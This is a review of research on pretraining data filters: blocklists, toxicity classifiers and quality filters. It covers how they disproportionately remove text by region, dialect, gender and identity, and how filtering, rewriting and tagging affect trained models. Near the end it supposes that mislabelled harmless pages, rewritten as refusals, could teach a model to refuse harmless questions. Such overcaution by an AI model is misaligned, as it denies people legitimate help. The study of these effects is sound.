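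The rates in *AboutMe* suggest that filters alone could not cause a hundredfold difference in page counts between regions. Suppose the web has 100 pages from one region for every page from another, and a filter removes 10% of the first region's pages and 24% of the second's, the 2.4-fold difference found for CLD2. The ratio rises from 100 to about 118. Four such filters in a row, with independent errors, would raise it to about 197. The smaller region would lose two-thirds of its pages, a serious loss, but most of the gap would have existed before any filtering.

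This estimate ignores pages in other languages, which an English filter removes almost entirely. Measuring the effect directly would require region labels for the data before and after filtering. This should be feasible for languages other than English, because Penedo and colleagues also released the FineWeb2 data from before their quality filters, and the labeling method needs only the pages' addresses.

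The dominance of American English in pretraining data raises the same question. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms in six pretraining datasets. British forms are also standard in many other countries, including India, Nigeria and Australia. The share of American spellings was 75% in C4, 73% in Wikipedia and 87% in a collection of books. The split was more even for vocabulary, with American words at 67% in C4. American forms were also more common in all 21 post-training datasets they examined.

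The audit treats an even split between American and British forms as neutral, but we should expect more American forms if Americans write more of the English web than people who use British forms. The audit also has no unfiltered web data for comparison. Wikipedia's articles haven't been through a web quality filter, yet their share of American forms is almost as high as C4's. Much of the imbalance therefore probably comes from what people publish.

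The models show the same imbalance. All ten that Nayeem and Rafiei tested predicted American forms more easily than British ones, even when both versions had the same number of tokens. Ordinary English prompts also usually produced American English. Asking for British English produced more British forms, but not always a majority. These results can't isolate the effect of pretraining data, because post-training data and tokenizers also tend to favor American forms.

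### Whether trained models know less about other places

The clearest training experiment involves images. For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind collected 100 billion pairs of web images and accompanying text, and trained models to match pictures with descriptions.

To test filtering, they trained identical models on three sets of 5 billion pairs from this collection. The first was a random sample of English pairs. For the second, they kept English pairs that scored high on CLIP, an OpenAI model that rates how well a text fits an image. For the third, they trained their own classifier to recognize matching pairs. The sets were the same size, so differences between the models can't come from the amount of data.

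The table shows error rates after each model had trained on 30 billion examples, or about six passes through its data. The Western average covers standard tests such as ImageNet. The cultural average covers the tests in the remaining rows and two similar ones.

| Test | Unfiltered | CLIP filter | Second filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western average | 23.2% | 22.1% | 23.4% |
| Cultural average | 49.5% | 55.0% | 61.8% |
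| Where a home photo was taken (Dollar Street) | 72.5% | 82.8% | 87.8% |
| Which country an object photo is from (GeoDE) | 68.9% | 78.2% | 86.8% |
| Landmarks around the world | 44.2% | 46.4% | 70.2% |
| Household objects (Dollar Street) | 49.4% | 51.4% | 47.1% |

The CLIP filter lowered the Western error rate by about 1 percentage point and raised the cultural error rate by more than 5 points. A developer who looked only at the standard tests would conclude that the filter had improved the data.

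The trade-off also got worse with more training. After 1 billion examples, the CLIP filter was 3.4 points better on the Western tests and 0.8 points worse on the cultural ones. By 30 billion examples, its advantage on the Western tests had fallen to 1.1 points and its deficit on the cultural ones had grown to 5.5, though neither changed steadily in between. A short trial run would have made this filter look much better than a long one did.

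The filters mostly weakened the models' ability to tell where a picture comes from. The models remained fairly good at naming ordinary objects, and the second filter improved their accuracy on Dollar Street, a collection of photos from homes at different income levels. On GeoDE's objects, the CLIP filter raised the error rate more for photos from Europe (5.2% to 6.0%) than for photos from Africa (7.9% to 8.4%). The second filter had a larger effect on Africa, where the error rate rose to 9.9%, compared with 5.5% for Europe.

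The study doesn't establish why the filters had these effects. CLIP may be worse at matching text with pictures of places that were rare in its own training data. If so, it would give those pairs low scores even when the text was accurate, and a model trained on the filtered data would then be weak on the same places.

The same study also suggests that models need a lot of data to learn about rarely represented places. With the same amount of computation, a model trained on 100 billion different pairs identified where Dollar Street photos came from 41.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for a model that saw 10 billion pairs ten times each. Across all model sizes, the larger dataset significantly improved scores on the cultural tests but made no significant difference on the Western ones. If a place appears in one pair in a million, a filter that keeps 5% of the data leaves few examples of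 it, even if the filter keeps pairs from every place at the same rate.

Wang's results don't transfer directly to text, because a text filter doesn't check whether words match a picture, and a language model can learn about Malawi from an encyclopedia written elsewhere. The evidence for text is more limited. The nine-language experiment in *FineWeb2* shows that language thresholds affect a text model's performance, but Penedo and colleagues tested reading, general knowledge and reasoning, and did not choose the tests for cultural fit. The models that Varshney and colleagues trained only on text with no ties to any region did slightly worse on MMLU, but that test covers too many subjects to show whether the models lost points on questions about places.

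## Toxicity tagging: text removed by dialect, gender and origin

Developers use toxicity filters to keep slurs, harassment and pornography out of training data. These filters can also remove harmless text about particular groups, because people use some of the same words to describe a group, to insult it and to advertise pornography.

### C4's blocklist and the first audit

C4's blocklist is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words", more than 400 words that engineers at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, had compiled to clean up search suggestions. Orr interviewed one of C4's creators about the choice for *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. The nine-person team had no data specialist and didn't want to decide for itself what counts as good web content, and Google wouldn't let it publish its own list. The creator called the ready-made list "the best bad option" and said that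 the loss of text about marginalized groups was "somewhat expected but not intended".

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) was the first audit of the list. It compared C4 with a version made with every filter except the blocklist. The list removed 30 million of 395 million documents (about 8%) but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%), so the documents it removed were on average more than three times as long as those it kept.

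A rule that discards any page containing a single listed word is more likely to remove long pages than short ones. If one word in 20,000 is on the list and the matches fall at random, a 400-word page has a 2% chance of removal and a 4,000-word page has an 18% chance. A novel or a court judgment is therefore much more likely to be removed than a short advertisement.

To find out what the list had removed, Dodge and colleagues grouped 100,000 of the discarded documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law and politics.

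Among 22 sets of identity terms, those for sexual orientation, such as "gay" and "bisexual", were the most likely to appear in removed documents. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, including pages about same-sex marriage. Most of this small sample was therefore the kind of text the C4 team wanted to remove.

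In the best-known result, Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a detector labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned. African American English has its own grammatical rules, which allow sentences such as "She at the library". Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built the detector from tweets and US census data in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). It estimates how closely a text's words match the language of different ethnic groups.

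The Hispanic figure is less reliable than the others. The detector's creators were unsure what it had learned about Hispanic-aligned language and left that category out of their own analysis.

The figure for African American English may be too high, because the blocklist includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. The blocklist removes every page containing this word, and those pages are probably also more likely to be marked as African American English. Pages in the same dialect without the word may be much less likely to be removed. Dodge and colleagues still recommend against using any blocklist, because the meaning of a "bad" word depends on the context and the speaker.

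### Confusing mention and dialect with abuse

A blocklist can't distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same slur quoted by a historian, journalist or victim to describe what happened. Classifiers take more of the text into account, but they often confuse the two as well.

*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests this with replies that experts wrote to hateful statements. One reply has to repeat a claim about Jewish greed to explain that the claim comes from medieval stereotypes. The table shows how often four classifiers wrongly flagged such replies and how often they missed the original hate speech.

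| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective API (toxicity score) | 20% | 37% |
| RoBERTa hate-speech model | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The samples were small, so each figure could be off by 5 to 10 percentage points. Still, the first classifier missed most of the hate speech and flagged about a quarter of the replies to it, so lowering its sensitivity would not solve the problem.

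Gligorić and colleagues also asked GPT-4 whether each reply was using or mentioning the harmful claim. Across hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the replies that it had recognized as mentions and 15.8% of those it hadn't. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. Newer language models probably make fewer of these errors, but developers usually filter pretraining data with much smaller classifiers.

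Dialect causes errors because toxicity classifiers learn from human labels, and many raters find ordinary African American English offensive. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarizes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. At least some of the error comes from the raters, since they were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

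Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five sets of labeled tweets. The classifiers from all five sets tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than standard English.

More recently, Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in standard English. Toxic-bert is a public classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, as was the Allen Institute's filter. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for the African American English tweets and 0.15 for the standard English ones. This is weak evidence of error, because nobody checked whether the two sets of tweets were equally harmless, and Ghimire used dialect labels from the same tweet-based detector as Dodge and colleagues.

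Comparing sentences that differ in a single word avoids this problem. Ghimire gave toxic-bert two versions of a sentence about a man pointing a gun at a woman. The score was 0.68 when the man was Christian and 0.90 when he was Muslim, so a filter with a threshold of 0.7 would remove only the version about the Muslim man.

Developers can reduce the dialect error. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to make a classifier rely less on signs of the dialect. Their classifier wrongly flagged much less text in African American English and was almost as good at detecting hate speech.

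### African American English in pretraining datasets

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used the same detector to look for African American English, which they call African American Language, in 12 open datasets. The table shows the share of documents the detector marked as African American Language in four of them, and in C4 before its blocklist was applied.

| Dataset | Share of documents |
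|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2, lightly filtered | 0.18% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 0.03% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |

The two C4 figures correspond to 447,032 and 280,604 documents, so the blocklist removed 37% of the documents marked as African American Language, close to the 42% in the earlier audit. FineWeb-Edu's filter seems to have cut the dialect's share of FineWeb about thirtyfold. That would help explain why the model trained on FineWeb-Edu was so much worse at predicting tweets in the dialect.

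These counts depend on a detector that is often wrong about web pages. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or computational linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 texts it had flagged. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%.

The detector was trained on tweets, and many of the texts it wrongly labeled African American Language were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Another was a passage in Hawaiian Creole. The readers saw only texts with a probability of at least 50%, which make up about a fifth of those counted in C4. The rest were counted because African American Language was the most likely of the four categories, even though its probability was below 50%. The true shares could therefore be well below those in the table, unless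 the detector also misses many texts in the dialect.

Deas and colleagues also found some independent evidence in grammar, using another tool to look for 17 constructions, such as the habitual "be" in "He be driving". All of them were less common after blocklist filtering. Omission of "is" or "are" changed the most, going from the most common of these constructions to one of the less common. The blocklist therefore changes which features of the dialect a model is trained on, as well as how much of the dialect remains.

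Some of the remaining text poorly represents how people speak. The readers thought 51% of the C4 texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a person, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. About 12% of the C4 documents the detector marked shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics.

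The blocklist removed many texts that the readers considered stereotypical or inappropriate for a model to produce, but they still judged 24.5% of the remaining texts stereotypical and 28.9% inappropriate. The readers barely agreed on which texts were inappropriate, and their agreement on which were stereotypical was no better than chance.

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 pages marked as African American Language and as White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with White Americans. The filters included language identifiers, the Allen Institute's toxicity classifier, reference-set filters and educational-value scores. Thirteen of the 16 gave White Mainstream English higher scores on average. Two of the other three were trained to recognize Wikipedia.

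This result is less conclusive than it appears. The team used only pages that the detector classified with at least 80% confidence, and in C4 the readers had found the dialect in less than a third of such texts. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the supposed African American Language in the test was something else, such as lists of keywords, which a good filter should reject. The pages in the two groups also differed in length. An average score doesn't show how many pages a developer would remove at a given threshold.

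In a second test, the team used texts of known origin: tweets, hip-hop lyrics and interviews with speakers of the dialect. Eleven of the 16 filters favored the interviews over the tweets and lyrics, so the filters don't reject everything in the dialect. However, the test had no comparable texts in White Mainstream English. Deas and colleagues also point out that interview transcripts are rare online, so the choice of sources may affect the dialect's share of pretraining data more than filters do.

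### Mentions of women and men

Few developers check for these effects. In their survey of 55 reports on models and datasets, Stranisci and Hardmeier single out the Allen Institute's *Dolma* as a rare case where developers tested their toxicity classifier on different English dialects.

The table gives Stranisci and Hardmeier's full results for toxicity filters, showing the share of mentions of named people that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

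| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Jigsaw-trained fastText | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Four of the five filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men from the same group. Perspective removed mentions of each group at almost the same rate. Origin had no consistent effect: C4's list removed mentions of Western people more often, while the HateBase list removed mentions of post-colonial people more often.

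Subject matter explains some of the gender gap. "Pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, although it wasn't among the five most common before filtering. A developer who wants to exclude pornography would want these mentions removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't recalculate the rates without mentions of pornographic actors, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from harmless text.

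C4's list would also have little effect on the overall balance, lowering women's share of mentions from 21.5% to about 21.2%. As with the regional gaps, most of the imbalance existed before this filter.

The two quality filters in the same test had the opposite effect. The Wikipedia-based one removed 15.1% of mentions of Western men and 12.7% of mentions of Western women, and the Reddit-based one removed 44.6% and 33.1%.

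### Filters compared with moderation models

In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared pretraining filters with the moderation models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs after release, in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. If both flag text about the same groups, a chatbot may learn less about those groups and also have more of its answers about them blocked.

The audit tested four filters and three moderation models on sentences from about 100,000 Common Crawl documents. The filters were C4's blocklist, the HateBase list, the Allen Institute's Jigsaw-trained classifier and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The moderation models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, an academic model.

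MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance) of 0.60, while Llama Guard's kappas with them were only 0.34 and 0.30. Among the filters, C4's blocklist agreed best with the moderation models, at 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any of the moderation models.

Surprisingly, the moderation models, which have billions of parameters, agree best with C4's word list. Stranisci and colleagues think the models rely heavily on the same words. Alternatively, the models and the list may both detect sexual content, which the other filters weren't designed to find. Testing the models on medical or legal sentences that contain listed words would help distinguish between these explanations.

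The next table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned certain groups.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| HateBase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Jigsaw-trained fastText | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
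| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

C4's list and the three moderation models flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, but the other three filters did not. The list and the moderation models also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

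The rates in the newer audit are so high because, according to the paper, they come from sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. They don't mean that C4's list would remove three-quarters of all web text about transgender people. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples from the same crawl, the list removed only 2% to 4% of mentions of named people.

This way of choosing sentences can make the list appear to treat groups differently when it doesn't. Suppose C4's list flags 20 of every 1,000 cisgender mentions and 20 of every 1,000 transgender ones. The other filters flag another 20 of the cisgender mentions but only 5 of the transgender ones. Among flagged sentences, the list then accounts for 20 of 40 cisgender mentions (50%) and 20 of 25 transgender ones (80%). The ratio is 1.6, although the list flags both groups at the same rate.

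If sexual words account for more of the flagged transgender mentions, moderation models that react to sexual content could flag more of those mentions too. Some of that content may really be pornography, and the audit doesn't compare transgender and cisgender mentions on the same subject.

The figures are also inconsistent. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would total at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they total about 77%. Either some unflagged sentences were included or the thresholds changed between steps, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution.

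The figures for Central America are the most extreme and probably the least reliable. Only 9,975 sentences mentioned any world region. The paper doesn't give the number for Central America, only a minimum of 50 for each region it analyzed. The rates of 99.3% from C4's list and 8.1% from the toxicity classifier are what one would expect if a few websites repeated the same sexual phrases. The paper's confidence intervals for these rates treat every sentence as independent, so they would not reflect such repetition. Counting websites instead of sentences would show whether the pattern is widespread.

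### Two students' judgments

Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences. The students were asked whether they would remove each sentence, rather than whether it was toxic, and what harm could come from keeping or removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the moderation models flagged.

One of the sentences they would have kept describes a film's characters, including a "baby dyke" and a drag queen who resembles the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another explains how to examine a wart by scraping off a little skin. The Jigsaw-trained classifier flagged this sentence, but one student thought removing it would deprive people of health information.

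The researchers deliberately oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 88.5% figure does not estimate how much filters wrongly remove from the web. A filter is more likely to be wrong when the systems disagree than when they all flag a sentence. If the students would have kept half of the text on which all systems agree, for example, the rate for a typical sample could be much lower.

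Two readers are also too few to settle what counts as harmful. They agreed 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance because they would have kept most sentences. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. The students also reached different conclusions about similar texts. They recommended removing an advertisement for webcam performers because it objectified sex workers, but keeping one for escorts in Hyderabad so that sex workers would not disappear from the data.

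### Harmful text that passes the filters

The filters also keep a lot of harmful text. All four passed the webcam advertisement and another for cannabis sweets, which the students marked as an invitation to drug use. Neither advertisement depends on slurs or obscenities, so few of their words would match a word list.

Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each moderation model labeled between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe, or roughly 1.5% to 4%. About 69% of Llama Guard's unsafe labels were for intellectual property or privacy. No filter in the audit was designed to detect either, so these are gaps in the filters' coverage rather than classification errors.

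MD-Judge's verdicts are more relevant, because about three-quarters of them (2,948 sentences) fell under "representation and toxicity", which HateBERT, the HateBase list and the Jigsaw-trained classifier are all supposed to cover. But the students would have kept most of the text that moderation models flagged, so many of these sentences may be harmless too. Without human labels for a random sample of the unflagged sentences, nobody can calculate the filters' recall.

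Quality filters don't make up for this gap. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, the Reddit-based filter kept 69.3% of the flagged sentences, compared with 55% of all sentences, and the Wikipedia-based filter also kept a larger share of the flagged ones. A developer who relied on either filter for safety would therefore end up with a slightly higher proportion of flagged text than before filtering.

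## What removing toxic text does to the trained model

A model trained on data without the most toxic pages writes less toxic text. It also tends to be slightly worse at recognizing toxicity, and sometimes at unrelated tasks. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, and few experiments separate the effect of losing toxic text from the effect of the classifier's mistakes.

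### Filtering C4 at five thresholds

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the Pile and on C4 without its blocklist. They scored every document with the Perspective API, which rates the toxicity of text from 0 to 1, and removed documents that scored above one of five thresholds. For one more model, they removed C4's least toxic documents instead.

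The table shows changes relative to a model trained on the study's full C4 dataset. Toxic output combines three measures of what a model writes when prompted, detection combines four datasets, and question answering covers about 30 datasets.

| Documents removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 (least toxic) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
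| Above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are tiny by current standards and the team fine-tuned them on individual tasks instead of giving them the general post-training that assistants receive. But later work still starts from this trade-off, in which the strictest filter halved toxic output but made the model worse at the other two tasks.

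Longpre and colleagues point out that some of the loss in question-answering performance may come from having less text. However, a quality filter that removed 27% of C4 raised performance by 1.2%, so a smaller dataset isn't always worse. Documents in C4 with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality, so the toxicity filter was probably discarding fiction and other long prose along with the insults.

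A better control is to remove the same amount of harmless text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports this comparison for very small models, using a collection in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping those sentences slightly lowered performance and significantly reduced the models' bias. Dropping the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the performance loss in that experiment came from having less text, and the additional reduction in bias came from removing toxic text.

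### Worse predictions for text about women and minorities

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, had already found that filtering out toxic text makes a model much worse at predicting such text, an effect that average scores don't show. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models at DeepMind on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter kept only 22% of documents. It raised the model's loss (lower loss means better prediction) by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic.

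The increase in loss also depended on whom the text was about and what dialect it was in. Before filtering, the loss was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for the sentences about women. It also raised the loss more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for White-aligned tweets.

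Few developers would want filtering to make a model worse at reading biographies of actresses. Classifier error and the deliberate removal of pornography are both plausible causes. Welbl and colleagues cannot tell these causes apart because they had no model trained with an unbiased filter for comparison.

The classifier's errors also distort measurements of the trained model's toxicity. After models were strongly detoxified, human raters found that most of the outputs Perspective scored as likely toxic were harmless. Of the outputs from the most strictly detoxified model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Longpre and colleagues also measured toxic output with Perspective, so their heavily filtered models may have been less toxic than measured.

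### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, so its toxicity after post-training matters more. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that including some toxic text in the pretraining data makes toxicity easier to suppress later.

One argument starts from how a network stores concepts. The network represents many of them roughly as directions in a space of numbers, and because there are more concepts than the space has dimensions, the directions overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the one for medical vocabulary, for example, suppressing toxicity will also damage the model's medical writing.

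Li and colleagues call this overlap entanglement. A concept's entanglement is the largest value of |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| between its own direction *v*ᵢ and the direction *v*ⱼ of any other concept, with all directions scaled to length 1. It is 0 if the concept's direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. The team first trained a toy network to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, where some pair of patterns must overlap by at least √((12 − 4) ÷ (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. A pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and the gap shrank as the team added examples of it.

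They then trained 1-billion-parameter Olmo models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of C4 text the same. To see how clearly each model represented toxicity, they trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the activity of its attention heads. These heads are the components that carry information between words. The average probe was about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none. This gain was small, but the 25% model also had more heads whose probes were especially accurate.

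While the model is writing, steering shifts the activity of only the 30 most accurate heads away from the toxic direction. The team tested weak, medium and strong shifts. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, and direct preference optimization (DPO), a post-training method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers.

The next table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. ToxiGen is a set of statements about minority groups, and RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations.

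| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity was lowest at a 4chan share of 10%. It rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered C4 model.

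Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's ordinary predictions more than the C4 model's (loss on web text of 3.23 against 2.88), so comparing the two at the same steering strength overstates the 4chan model's advantage. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model, with a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the C4 model. The 4chan model is then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO result is more convincing because the two models had nearly the same loss and the 4chan model was less toxic on both tests.

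Li and colleagues also attacked both models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of this shows what would happen if a developer turned off a toxicity filter. Welbl and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 4.3% of documents in GPT-2's training data and 0.6% of those in C4 were toxic. A developer would probably have to add toxic text deliberately to reach 10%. Much of the text a filter rejects is also very different from 4chan posts.

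### Does a model need toxic text to recognize it?

The experiments support the claim that models trained on less toxic text are somewhat worse at detecting toxicity, mostly in difficult cases. They don't support the stronger claim, used as an argument against toxicity filtering, that a model that has never read abuse won't recognize it in other people's writing or its own.

Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter lowered the detection score only from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen, but from 84.2 to 75.6 on the last round of DynaHate, a collection of examples written to fool classifiers. Welbl and colleagues built a toxicity detector on the model's internal activity, and their strictest filter lowered the detector's F1 score from 0.78 to 0.73.

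Developers can also supply examples of abuse after pretraining. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on labeled examples before testing how well they detected abuse, and this seems to have been enough for the easier tests. A model could also learn about abuse from text that describes or responds to it. A filter that removed only the abuse would keep that text, but real classifiers often flag it too.

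### Rewriting and tagging harmful pages

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to keep the information in harmful pages. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). The team scored the rest with both Qwen 2.5 7B and a small classifier trained on labels like these, and took the higher score for each page.

They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on several versions of the data. One contained only pages that scored 0. For the next, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3, adding context and warnings. The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and then rewrote those dialogues as moral lessons. Finally, they inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in harmful pages. When a model trained on these pages generates text, a search procedure repeatedly discards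 the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

After post-training that included safety examples, every model refused nearly all harmful requests. The team then fine-tuned the models on math problems, which tends to weaken refusals, and measured how often they complied with such requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
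| Score-0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| All of these, with tags and the search procedure | 8.4% |

Removal alone made the model less safe by this measure. Maini and colleagues say this happened because the model was never trained on unsafe patterns and so didn't learn how to respond to them. But their filter missed about 5% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, so those pages stayed in the "safe" data.

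The filter also removed much more than toxic text. The scoring instructions give 1 point for mild profanity or a passing reference to alcohol, and 2 points for mild medical advice without a disclaimer. The filter could remove a clinic's page on contraception even if the classifier followed these instructions perfectly, so the experiment tests the effect of removing anything slightly sensitive. The model trained on the filtered data still averaged 42.7% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on unfiltered data.

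The refusal dialogues closely resemble ordinary safety training, so the gains from them don't show that a model needs toxic text. The rewritten pages are better evidence that information about harmful subjects helps, because adding them brought the rate below that of the unfiltered model. But the rewriting also added warnings and moral commentary, which may have helped more than the information did.

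The team's follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), supports rewriting over removal. The researchers started the rewriting and refusals at different points in a 600-billion-token training run. Before post-training, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four compared. With ordinary text generation, the safest models were those that switched to the new data after 20% or 60% of training. The comparison didn't include a model trained on unfiltered data, so it can't confirm that removal is worse than doing nothing. It also used the same data and model size as the first study, so it isn't an independent replication.

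Rewriting can remove facts along with abuse. One original page in *Safety Pretraining* describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The published excerpt of the rewritten version, a conversation between a parent and a child, mentions neither the city nor the year. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) proposes a different method, which makes toxic words less likely as the model rewrites the text, because earlier rewriting methods often drift from the original meaning.

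### When the classifier is wrong

Maini and colleagues didn't vary their classifier's error rate, so their results can't show which method is most robust to its mistakes. But the way each method works suggests how those mistakes would affect it.

| Method | Harmless page that the classifier flags | Harmful page that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model never trains on the page. | The model trains on it as ordinary text. |
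| Rewriting | The model trains on a version with warnings, or on a refusal if the score was high. | The model trains on it as ordinary text. |
| Tagging | The model trains on the full page with warning tags. | The model trains on it without tags, which weakens the link between the tag and harm. |

Tagging keeps the most information, and a developer can turn off the search procedure later if it causes problems. But classifier errors still affect the model's output. If the classifier often tags harmless text in one dialect as toxic, the model will learn to associate that dialect with danger, and the search procedure will avoid it.

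Rewriting could do more harm than removal when the classifier is badly wrong. Llama 3.1 8B scored an article about a student's robotic sunglasses 4, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". The team didn't use that model for its final scores, but rewriting would have turned a page with such a score into an example of refusing a harmful request. If many of these pages were about one harmless subject, a model trained on them might learn to refuse questions about it.

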